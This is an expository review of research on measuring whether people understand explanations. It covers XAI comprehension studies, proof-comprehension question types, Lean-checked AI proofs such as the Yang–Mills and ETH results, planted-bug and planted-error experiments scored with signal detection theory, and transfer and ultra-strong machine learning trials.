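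People understood the stated part of the map and the ranking best, but they also over-read those two explanations the most. They rated the same two easiest to understand, so a designer relying on those ratings would have picked the explanations most likely to mislead. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation that is easy to understand is also easy to over-interpret. But the evidence for a general trade-off is thin. It comes from four explanations with one open statement each, and people did poorly on both parts of the whole model. Individuals did not show a trade-off either, since those who did well on the stated parts were neither clearly better nor clearly worse on the open ones. It is safer to conclude that a tester can infer almost nothing from a good score on the stated part about whether the person will over-read the rest.

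Confidence didn't reliably show who had understood, either. People who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't on the stated parts, but less confident on the open parts. The difference on the open parts was significant for the ranking and the whole model.

Some of the over-reading may have come from general knowledge. Many people know that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, so they could have marked the statement about BMI as true without using the ranking. This is the same task knowledge shortcut, but here it produces wrong answers. A tester could check for this by giving the measurements invented names.

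### Ten questions about a credit limit

*Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026 by a team that includes three of the same researchers, examined where the wrong answers come from and whether a chatbot could prevent them. A neural network scored applicants for a higher credit limit, using six facts about each. In interviews, nine people looked at curves showing how one applicant's score would change if a single fact changed and the others stayed the same. All nine thought the shape or steepness of a curve showed how much that fact had affected the applicant's current score, which it doesn't. A steep curve means that changing the fact would change the score a lot, but the applicant's present value may have had little effect.

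Showing the interviewees other explanations alongside the curves didn't reliably correct their misreadings. One person wrongly ranked the facts from the curves, then saw a similar ranking in a feature attribution and took the agreement as proof that the curves could be read that way.

The main experiment had 316 participants. Half saw feature attributions and half saw curves, and each half had three groups. The first group had only the explanation and a short note about it. The second could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. The third had the full guide, which did the same and then showed a different explanation that answered the question. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

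Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For each applicant, the five questions were:

1. Which two facts had the biggest impact on the score?
2. Did a particular fact count for or against the applicant?
3. Would the score go up or down if that fact increased?
4. What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?
5. Does a pattern seen here hold for all applicants?

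Every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation". A person can answer questions 1 and 2 from the attribution and questions 3 and 4 from the curves. The design is clever because each question's correct answer depends on the explanation, so the wording alone can't reveal it.

| Group | Attribution: answerable | Attribution: unanswerable | Curves: answerable | Curves: unanswerable |
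|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | about 76% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | – | 34.3% |
| Full guide | 80.4% | 65.7% | about 89% | 60.6% |

The two approximate figures come from the overall scores and are consistent with the reported gain of 13.4 points. Those scores don't give a reliable figure for the missing cell, but the study found no significant difference in that cell between the full guide and the simpler chatbot.

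A single total score would be misleading because six of the ten questions were unanswerable. A person who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60%, well above the groups that had only an explanation. The full guide did more than make people cautious, since their scores on the answerable questions also rose.

It is less certain how much of the gain came from the guide's method, because people with a chatbot spent six or seven minutes using it while the control group had nothing to do. About 78% of the questions they asked the chatbot went beyond the explanation, so they had repeated practice with cases where "cannot tell" was the right answer. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since people used them for similar lengths of time. On unanswerable questions, people with the full guide scored higher than those with the other chatbot, by 16 points for attributions and 26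 for curves. Perhaps people understand better why the first explanation doesn't answer a question after seeing something that does.

Telling people about the limits also made them less satisfied. Participants whose chatbot only pointed out what the attribution did not settle understood it better than the control group did, but rated it as less detailed.

### Seven kinds of question about a proof

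When the explanation is a proof, exam questions usually test recall. *La lectura de demostraciones matemáticas*, a set of slides presenting research on reading proofs, describes the common practice of having students reproduce proofs they have memorised. Mejía-Ramos and four colleagues (2012) proposed an alternative with seven kinds of question in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*. Three are local, meaning a reader can answer them from one or two lines of the proof, and the other four concern the whole proof.

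We can try these questions on a short proof that any six different whole numbers from 1 to 10 include two consecutive numbers.

*Proof.* Sort the numbers from 1 to 10 into five pairs: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, 9 and 10. There are six chosen numbers and only five pairs, so two of the chosen numbers are in the same pair. Numbers in the same pair are consecutive.

| Kind of question | Example | Good answer |
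|---|---|---|
| *Local:* meaning | Does the claim cover the choice 1, 3, 5, 7, 9? | No, that is only five numbers |
| *Local:* logical status | Does the proof need all consecutive numbers to share a pair? | No, only that numbers sharing a pair are consecutive |
| *Local:* justification | Why must two chosen numbers share a pair? | There are more numbers than pairs |
| *Whole:* main idea | Sum up the proof in a sentence | Six numbers can't fit into five pairs of neighbours without filling one |
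| *Whole:* structure | Which part fails if we choose five numbers? | The part showing that two share a pair |
| *Whole:* example | If we choose 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10, which two numbers does the argument find? | 7 and 8 |
| *Whole:* transfer | Show that any six of the numbers include two that add up to 11 | Use the pairs 1 and 10, 2 and 9, 3 and 8, 4 and 7, 5 and 6 |

The example question separates people who follow the argument from people who solve the problem themselves. Someone who ignores the proof and scans the list for neighbours will probably answer 2 and 3, which are consecutive but come from different pairs. A tester could add a question in the style of Xuan and colleagues, such as whether the proof shows that six is the smallest number that works. The correct answer is no, because showing that also requires an example of five numbers with no neighbours, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.

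Good wrong options for such questions are hard to write because the writer already understands the proof. A later project, described in the grants database Grantome, began by interviewing a small group of mathematics students, who answered open-ended questions about three proofs. The researchers used the responses to develop the tests. Wrong options taken from real answers are more tempting than invented ones. AAAS-IUSE's *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level*, a summary of the project that followed, reports that this work produced valid and reliable tests.

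University teachers have also used the model. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh blog post, reports a mean score of around 75% on multiple-choice questions in a third-year course and says that students found them quite hard. Part of that score probably came from lucky guesses. If each question had four options, students who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would average 75%.

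Researchers disagree about whether the seven kinds of question measure different abilities. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, had people summarise a proof while they could still see it. Judges then compared the summaries two at a time, and their choices gave each summary a score. Davies argues that for students early in a degree, proof comprehension is a single ability. If so, a summary might replace a longer test. But with harder proofs, a person can understand the proof at one level but not the other. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague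 wrote a different proof of it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A computer can now check a proof step by step. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is software that does this checking for proofs written as code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of which came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

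The check settles whether the proof is correct without anyone having to understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes learning that an AI had solved a problem left open by a theorem Yuen proved in 2016. Yuen presumed that the new proof was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version, but hadn't yet had time to study it. At that point, even an expert was accepting the result on someone else's word, without understanding why it was true.

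Reading the proof may help less than one would hope. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher says the AI proof that solved their open problem was superficially well written but very hard to read. It gave little intuition and used a lot of new notation, and the AI seemed to push through complications where most people would have looked for a simpler route.

### Is it the right theorem?

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. Physicists use the theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee to examine the proof. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, mentions 1,147 pages still to be released after the Lean version.

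*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's fourth statement, explains that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

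In the 2012 model, most of this belongs to the first local question, about the meaning of terms and statements. The committee's second statement describes this kind of work: comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones, and the formal version with the informal one. This local work was still difficult, because to write a stronger test, the committee had to think of ways something could satisfy the formal theorem without being Yang–Mills theory. To find the uncredited work, they had to recognise where parts of the construction came from, which is closer to a question about structure.

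None of this shows that the committee could summarise the proof's main idea or use its method elsewhere. They may well be able to, but accepting the result didn't require it. Douglas and colleagues still plan meetings to help people understand the work.

### Simpler proofs within days

Experts showed more of the whole-proof abilities after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which accepts any of three settings. The question is whether some choice of settings meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, any faster method still needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm.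 Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is:

2^(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*)

Since log log *n* grows more slowly than √log *n*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*, however small.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that did not aim for the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow advises people who want to understand the argument to start with O'Donnell's version. Simplifying the proof this way requires knowing which parts refute the hypothesis and which only improve the speed, so it is good evidence that O'Donnell and Kintali could identify the main idea and the structure.

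Other researchers showed transfer by adapting a proof's method to a new problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines a second refutation, which Anthropic published. The paper uses the same recursion with different table entries to count, for every *j*, how many choices of settings meet exactly *j* of the conditions. Repeating the original proof wouldn't produce these counts.

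Several responses that look just as impressive needed only the result. Fortnow explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. He says in the same post that he hasn't verified the proof. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) makes a similar point about problems whose solution must form a connected network, where a natural translation turns *n* points into about *n* log *n* variables. Putting that number into the formula gives an exponent of roughly:

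*n* × log log *n* × √log *n*

This is larger than *n*, so the translation is slower than trying every set of points. Anyone who can handle logarithms could work this out from the running time alone. Likewise, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds earlier results on a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict. This work requires a deep understanding of the field and of exactly what the refutation leaves open, but not necessarily of how the refutation works.

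These examples also show only what a few leading experts did, and there is no record of who tried and failed. Those experts could have had help. Fortnow notes that a reader who gets stuck in a proof can now ask an AI, and a published simplification doesn't show how much of the thinking was the author's.

A controlled test would be easy to design. Researchers could randomly give graduate students either OpenAI's paper or O'Donnell's, then take away the papers and any AI and ask both groups the same questions. To test whether students understood the result, they could ask why the algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem. They could test understanding of the proof by asking which steps students could drop if they only wanted to refute the hypothesis, and how they would adapt the method to a related counting problem.

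## Finding planted bugs and planted errors

Comprehension questions are usually about what follows from a sound explanation. A tester can also plant a fault and see whether people find it. The fault may be a bug in the model, which people can find using a sound explanation, or an error in the explanation of a working model.

Suppose a bug makes the lender's software treat a blank debt box as a mark of 10. Fay leaves the box blank and scores 4 for both income and time in her job. Her letter accurately lists 5.0 points for debt, 1.2 for income and 0.8 for her job, and with 7.0 points she gets the loan. A reader who compares the letter with her application can see that the software gave her the top mark for debt even though she left the box blank. Now suppose the software works properly, but Ana's letter wrongly gives low income as the reason she was refused, so the error is in the explanation,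 as it was in Carl's letter.

### Scoring hits and false alarms

Objecting to a faulty item is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates into one score:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person who objects at random does so at the same rate for both kinds of item, so their d′ is 0 however often they object.

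Gwen and Hugo each check a pile of letters, some faulty and some sound:

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen | 80% | 60% | 0.842 | 0.253 | 0.59 |
| Hugo | 70% | 20% | 0.524 | −0.842 | 1.37 |

Gwen finds more of the faults, so she would rank first in a study that used only faulty letters. But she also rejects most of the sound letters, and Hugo is much better at telling faulty letters from sound ones.

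The same rates show how readily a person objects:

c = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

A negative c means that the person objects readily. Gwen's c is −0.55 and Hugo's is 0.16. If an explanation only makes people more suspicious, their hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise and c falls, while d′ stays about the same.

The formula doesn't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half to the number of objections and one to the number of items, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. One person's d′ is also very unreliable when there are few items.

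### Bugs in the model

In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, bugs fall into three classes according to where they enter. The researchers tested people on four examples, using models that identify ten breeds of dog:

| Class | What is faulty | Example in the user study |
|---|---|---|
| Data contamination | The training data | Each breed always appears on its own background, such as a canyon for beagles |
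| Data contamination | The training data | The breed labels are random |
| Model contamination | The numbers the model learned | The last layer of the network is reset |
| Test-time contamination | The inputs after training | The dogs belong to breeds the model has never seen |

The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells such models. For each model, they saw pictures of four breeds with the model's labels and heatmaps, rated how ready it was for customers from 1 to 5, and gave a reason. One of the models had no bug.

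People firmly rejected the models with random labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Anyone who knows dogs can reject, without looking at a heatmap, a model that calls a pug a Great Pyrenees. With the unfamiliar breeds, the model could name only the ten breeds it knew, so every prediction was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might depend less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

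The backgrounds are a better test of the heatmaps. The researchers kept the telltale backgrounds in the test pictures, so the model could give the right labels for a bad reason. These are the average ratings with three kinds of heatmap:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps. That seems too harsh for the first two kinds of heatmap. With those, people rated the buggy model 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the sound one, and most said the heatmap did not highlight what they had expected. The study had no group without heatmaps, but the strange backgrounds alone can't explain the lower ratings, because they didn't lower ratings with integrated gradients, where people rated the buggy model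 slightly higher than the sound one. Still, some people recommended the buggy model with every kind of heatmap, and participants rejected it less decisively than the models with wrong labels.

A person can find a bug from an explanation only if the explanation contains some trace of it. In a separate check without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model with a tenth of its pictures mislabelled. Its heatmaps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those of a model trained with the correct labels. If people had failed to find that bug from the heatmaps, the failure wouldn't have shown that they misunderstood them.

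Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that a bug suits a test of explanations only if it leaves the model right for the wrong reasons, because ordinary accuracy figures already reveal bugs that make its outputs wrong. They add that the bug should look natural, and that the tester should confirm the model has learned the planted rule by checking that it does much worse on the original data. In one earlier data set, researchers inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which left ungrammatical sentences that made the bug easy to notice. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review containing the word "movie". This misled the model, and its accuracy on test reviews containing the word fell to 47.5%.

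In the best-known example of a planted bug, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, of which eight were correct. The mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which parts of each picture it had used.

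| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is strong evidence that the explanations pointed people to the snow. But 12 students had already worked it out from the pictures alone, so a study that reported only the 25 would have overstated the explanations' effect. Nobody looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and the first round of questions may have prompted some students to look for a rule. The test also didn't include a sound classifier, so the results can't show how often people would have wrongly suspected one.

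Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of false alarms by having people choose between two models, so a person who distrusts everything gains no advantage. Both models classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. The first relied on accidental clues such as authors' names, and the researchers had removed many of those clues from the second model's training data. The first model scored higher on the original test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online read explanations of both models and were good at picking the one that did better on the new pages, even though it had scored lower on the original test.

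### Data scientists and the people at age 38

Finding a bug is harder when nobody says what kind of bug to expect. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six of them worked with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can display the curves. The other five used SHAP charts of a different model. The researchers asked about six issues:

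| Issue | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the data give the average age, 38, instead of the real one | 4 of 11 |
| One kind of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns hold the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data date from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

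Participants noticed about 2.5 issues each. This average overstates how much the charts helped, because a data scientist can recognise the last two issues without them. Participants noticed the four faults planted in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, or one in four. The marking was also generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet participants' average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant didn't know why being 38 raised the predicted income most, but accepted it because the chart showed it.

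*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* tested the same age-38 fault and added a group without explanations, which Kaur and colleagues did not have. The 80 online participants, 20 in each group, judged whether a model's training data contained the fault. They practised on 15 examples with feedback and then judged 15 more without it. Each example combined 1,000 people's data in scatter plots. The researchers also trained an algorithm to do the same task with the same information.

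| Information | People's accuracy | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | 100% |
| GAM | 64.4% | 100% |
| LIME | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

People did significantly better with SHAP or GAM than with LIME or predictions alone. The algorithm scored perfectly with SHAP and GAM, so both gave enough information to identify every case, but people still missed about a third of them. When the algorithm had the SHAP explanation of just one person's prediction, it scored only 63.2%, so an accurate explanation of a single case can reveal very little about a bug like this.

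These participants had an easier job than the data scientists in one respect, because feedback taught them what a single known fault looks like, while the data scientists had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. High scores after such training are evidence that people can recognise that fault, but they may still overlook a different one.

Studies of wrong advice have found smaller benefits. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reports that people could partly tell when an AI was right or wrong, but that explanations did not significantly change this ability. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations in ordinary language. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Their overall score for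 relying on the AI appropriately still rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice, because they followed correct advice more often. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### Errors in the explanation

The second kind of test puts the error in the explanation rather than in the model. Hoffman and colleagues call it the "glitch detector" task, in which people identify what is wrong with an explanation. They list it as a way to find out how someone thinks a system works, because it can reveal false or oversimplified beliefs. For instance, a reader who accepts the letter blaming Ana's income probably believes that income matters most. Mueller and colleagues also consider bug detection promising, because people explore a system instead of only reading about it.

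Hoffman and colleagues mention two weaknesses. Somebody has to build the glitches in, and "knowledge shields" may stop people from noticing them. A knowledge shield is an argument that lets a person keep an oversimplified idea when something contradicts it. For example, someone might defend the letter about Ana by supposing that the lender had a stricter rule for her kind of income.

Kaur and colleagues saw something similar when they planted errors in the charts themselves. They surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. One person in this group made up a story to fit the charts, in which education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white added up to a high income.

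People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the errors did register. But they were no less confident than other participants that the explanations were reasonable, and few people in any group voiced suspicions. They seem to have blamed the model instead of the charts. This is understandable, because a strange chart can mean either that the model is strange or that the chart is wrong. To tell which, people need to be able to check the chart against the model's behaviour, for example by changing one feature and seeing whether the output changes.

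Many participants couldn't read the charts well enough to find a fault in them. Only 5.6% accurately described what the scores meant in explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model. About two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use. Those with more years of machine learning experience rated it lower.

### Wrong reasons for the right bird

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how wrong explanations affect people's decisions. Their 136 participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The explanation was either a written description or three pictures of similar birds. Each person saw three birds in each of these combinations:

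| | Sound explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right species** | 3 birds | 3 birds |
| **Wrong species** | 3 birds | 3 birds |

The researchers chose the errors from what the AI had produced, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. In one case the AI correctly identified a cerulean warbler but said it had a grey head, which the species doesn't have. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially those who were not bird experts.

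The design doesn't show whether the non-experts noticed the errors. When the AI names the right species but wrongly says the bird has a grey head, a person who misses the error and accepts the answer will be correct, while a person who notices it may reject the answer and be wrong. Lower accuracy can therefore mean that people found the error and wrongly concluded that the species was wrong too. To find out whether people noticed the error, the tester has to ask about the explanation as well as the bird.

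Morrison and colleagues called an explanation sound if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler but showed three pictures of Tennessee warblers. That explanation counts as wrong because it didn't match the AI's answer, yet it could lead an attentive person to the right bird.

*Imperfections of XAI*, a later paper by the same team (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues), adds that people's cognitive styles affect how they make decisions with different kinds of explanation. Like the earlier study, it had 136 participants, so it may well be a further analysis of the same experiment and should not count as a replication.

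*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both while they had the AI's help and afterwards without it. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) call this kind of harm a misinformation effect and report that it extends to people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do a task. People who notice the errors are presumably misled less, so testing them later without the AI can give indirect evidence of whether they noticed.

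The same method suits explanations that language models write, including proofs. In the proof that any six numbers from 1 to 10 include two neighbours, the last step is that numbers in the same pair are consecutive. A tester could change it to "numbers are consecutive only if they are in the same pair". This is false, because 2 and 3 are consecutive but are in different pairs, and the argument no longer works. The theorem is still true, so readers who check only the conclusion won't find the error. A planted error is most informative when the final answer doesn't reveal it, for the same reason as with Idahl and colleagues' film reviews.

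### Warnings, rare faults and experts

A test that warns people about errors shows whether they can find a fault, while a test without a warning shows whether they would think to look for one. The participants who played quality testers had good reason to look for faults, and those who practised on the age-38 bug knew what to look for. People who use an AI at work usually get no such prompt. A warning may also make people object to everything, as Gwen does. To check for this, the tester can warn a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare both d′ and c between the groups. The warning about odd flats in the house-price experiments improved estimates, but it appeared only on odd flats, so nobody could raise a false alarm.

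Faults are usually far more common in experiments than in practice. The bird model was wrong on about 14% of the 1,864 pictures the researchers chose from, but on half of the pictures participants saw. Idahl and colleagues' "movie" bug affected fewer than 3.3% of reviews. Someone who inspects ten reviews at random has at most a 29% chance of seeing an affected one, and would need to inspect about 90 to have a 95% chance. Showing people only affected cases removes the need for this search, which may be the hardest part of finding a real bug.

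False alarms also matter more when faulty letters are rare. If 30 of 1,000 letters are faulty, Gwen will object to 24 of them and to 582 sound ones, so only 4% of her objections will be justified. Hugo will object to 21 faulty letters and 194 sound ones, so about 10% of his will be. Their d′ scores are the same as before, but a manager who had to investigate every objection would soon stop listening to Gwen. Hugo's objections might be worth investigating if a faulty letter could do serious harm.

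Experts pose a different problem, because they can find an error without using the explanation. An ornithologist who recognises the warbler can tell that the AI is wrong without reading its description. A high hit rate then measures knowledge of birds, which is another case of the task knowledge shortcut. Morrison and colleagues partly addressed this by testing everyone's knowledge of birds beforehand and recording their answer for each picture before the AI gave its own. A group that looks for the same faults without explanations, as in the age-38 experiment, would show how many experts find unaided.

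It also helps to ask people where the fault is. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses a system that detects named features of a sparrow, such as a white throat or a striped chest, and predicts the species from them. Participants can unselect any feature they think the system has wrongly detected. With this design, a tester can count each removal of a wrongly detected feature as a hit and each removal of a correctly detected one as a false alarm. An expert who already knows the species must still find the feature that caused the system's error to get credit.

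## Fault-finding trials: do people solve new problems better after a machine's explanation?

Finding a planted error involves only the case a person is looking at, while a transfer problem requires them to apply the idea to a new case. Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new problem closely resembles the one studied, and "far" when it looks different but has the same structure. Predicting Ben's loan from Ana's letter is near transfer, and the landlord's problem is somewhat farther. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) cites the psychologist Edward Thorndike's conclusion that transfer depends on identical elements in the two tasks. By that measure, the landlord's problem should be fairly easy, since it has marks, weights and a pass mark, like the letter.

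### Missing a useful analogy

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose rays can destroy a tumour. At full strength the rays also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and at low strength they don't affect the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Some students first read about a general who can't send his whole army down any one road to a fortress, because a large force would set off the mines. He sends small groups down different roads so that they arrive together.

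Of the students who read this story and were told it might contain a hint, 76% proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who read no story. In further experiments, far fewer students made the connection when they read the story without being told it might contain a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found that a hint helped significantly.

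Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish retrieving an earlier problem from memory, mapping it onto the new one, and learning. People who fail a transfer problem may therefore understand the explanation but not think of it. The tester can check by setting the problem first without a hint, then with a hint that reminds them of the explanation. Those who succeed only with the hint understood the idea well enough to use it but didn't notice that it applied.

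Failing even with a hint is better evidence of poor understanding, but not proof. In another version of Gick and Holyoak's story, the general splits up his army to stage an impressive parade. This version contained the same solution, but only 49% of its readers applied it to the tumour, because the general's problem no longer resembled the doctor's. More examples may help. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) built on experiments in which people read two such stories. The idea was that people can draw a general rule from two cases, and that this rule transfers better than either case alone.

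### Michie's criterion

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie set out three standards for machines that learn from examples. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends ultra-strong machine learning as a central objective for AI systems that do science, because it turns explanation into an empirical question.

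Researchers who test for it calculate:

effect of the explanation = average score with the explanation − average score from the examples alone

Both averages come from new cases, which people answer when they can no longer see the study material. The explanation is beneficial if the difference between the averages is significantly above zero and harmful if it is significantly below. This comparison is stricter than one with people who got no help, because the control group has had a chance to work out the idea for itself.

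Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such trial with 43 cognitive science students (*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, 2018). Their system used inductive logic programming, which learns rules in the form of logical statements. From a few examples, it had learned a rule about made-up chemicals with the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y". One group of 21 students studied the examples and averaged 1.76 out of 7. Another 21 saw the system's rule instead and averaged 4.33, which is 2.57 points higher. When the first group then saw the rule too, its average rose to 5.24.

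These figures leave out one student who found the rule unaided and got full marks. Including that student would raise the first average to about 2.0 and cut the effect to about 2.3, which is still large. But this was an undemanding test of the explanation. The rule was enough to answer every question, and the students already knew Prolog, the programming language it was written in, so they only had to apply it, which is near transfer at most.

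### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a machine's explanations can also make people perform worse. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half also saw words and pictures explaining the rule a program had learned.

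After the explanations, people did better than the control group at positions they could win in two moves (p = 0.028). The rule for these is to make two pairs while leaving the opponent none, since the opponent can block only one. The explanations made no difference for wins in a single move, and performance fell after them for wins in three moves (p = 0.005). The three-move rule is to make one pair, let the opponent block it, and then use the two-move rule. Someone who remembers only "make two pairs" will look for a move that three-move positions don't offer.

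Ai and colleagues propose two limits that form a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if its rule is too long for people to take in, and it can't help if applying the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. They measure length by how many rules a program of that size could express. In this game the number grows 32-fold with each added clause, from about a thousand for two clauses to a million for four and 34 billion for seven. The three-move rule has seven clauses, but the online participants could manage only about two, judging by how they described their strategies.

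The harm seems real, but the theory has less support. Ai and colleagues took the two-clause limit from the same experiment they used to test it, so the limit did not predict the result. The limit is also based on the number of rules a learner would have to search through, but these participants were shown the rule. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent benefit or harm.

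*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) analysed results from 79 people who used a balance to sort fruit by weight. People who first learned to merge two ordered rows later sorted jumbled rows better than people who learned sorting first. Half the participants saw explanations of merging, but these did not significantly improve either merging or sorting.

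The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Among those who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number using something like quick sort, an efficient method, rose from 7 to 13 out of 20 between training and test. But among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number using merge sort, also efficient, rose from 2 to 9 out of 20. The team's next paper lists this trial among those that met Michie's criterion, although it didn't meet it by the formula.

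### Faulty circuits, water pipes and lists

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations could teach a strategy that works in more than one setting. Participants saw diagrams of circuits in which batteries power lightbulbs through a series of gates. Exactly one gate was faulty, so a bulb was off. To find the fault, participants could add power at a chosen point. If the bulb came on, the fault lay before that point, and if not, it lay elsewhere. The best first test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible, because either result then rules out about half of them.

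Participants chose only the first test, and Ai and colleagues scored the choice by the information it provides. If *p* is the smaller group's share of the suspects, then:

information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| How the test divides eight suspects | Information |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |

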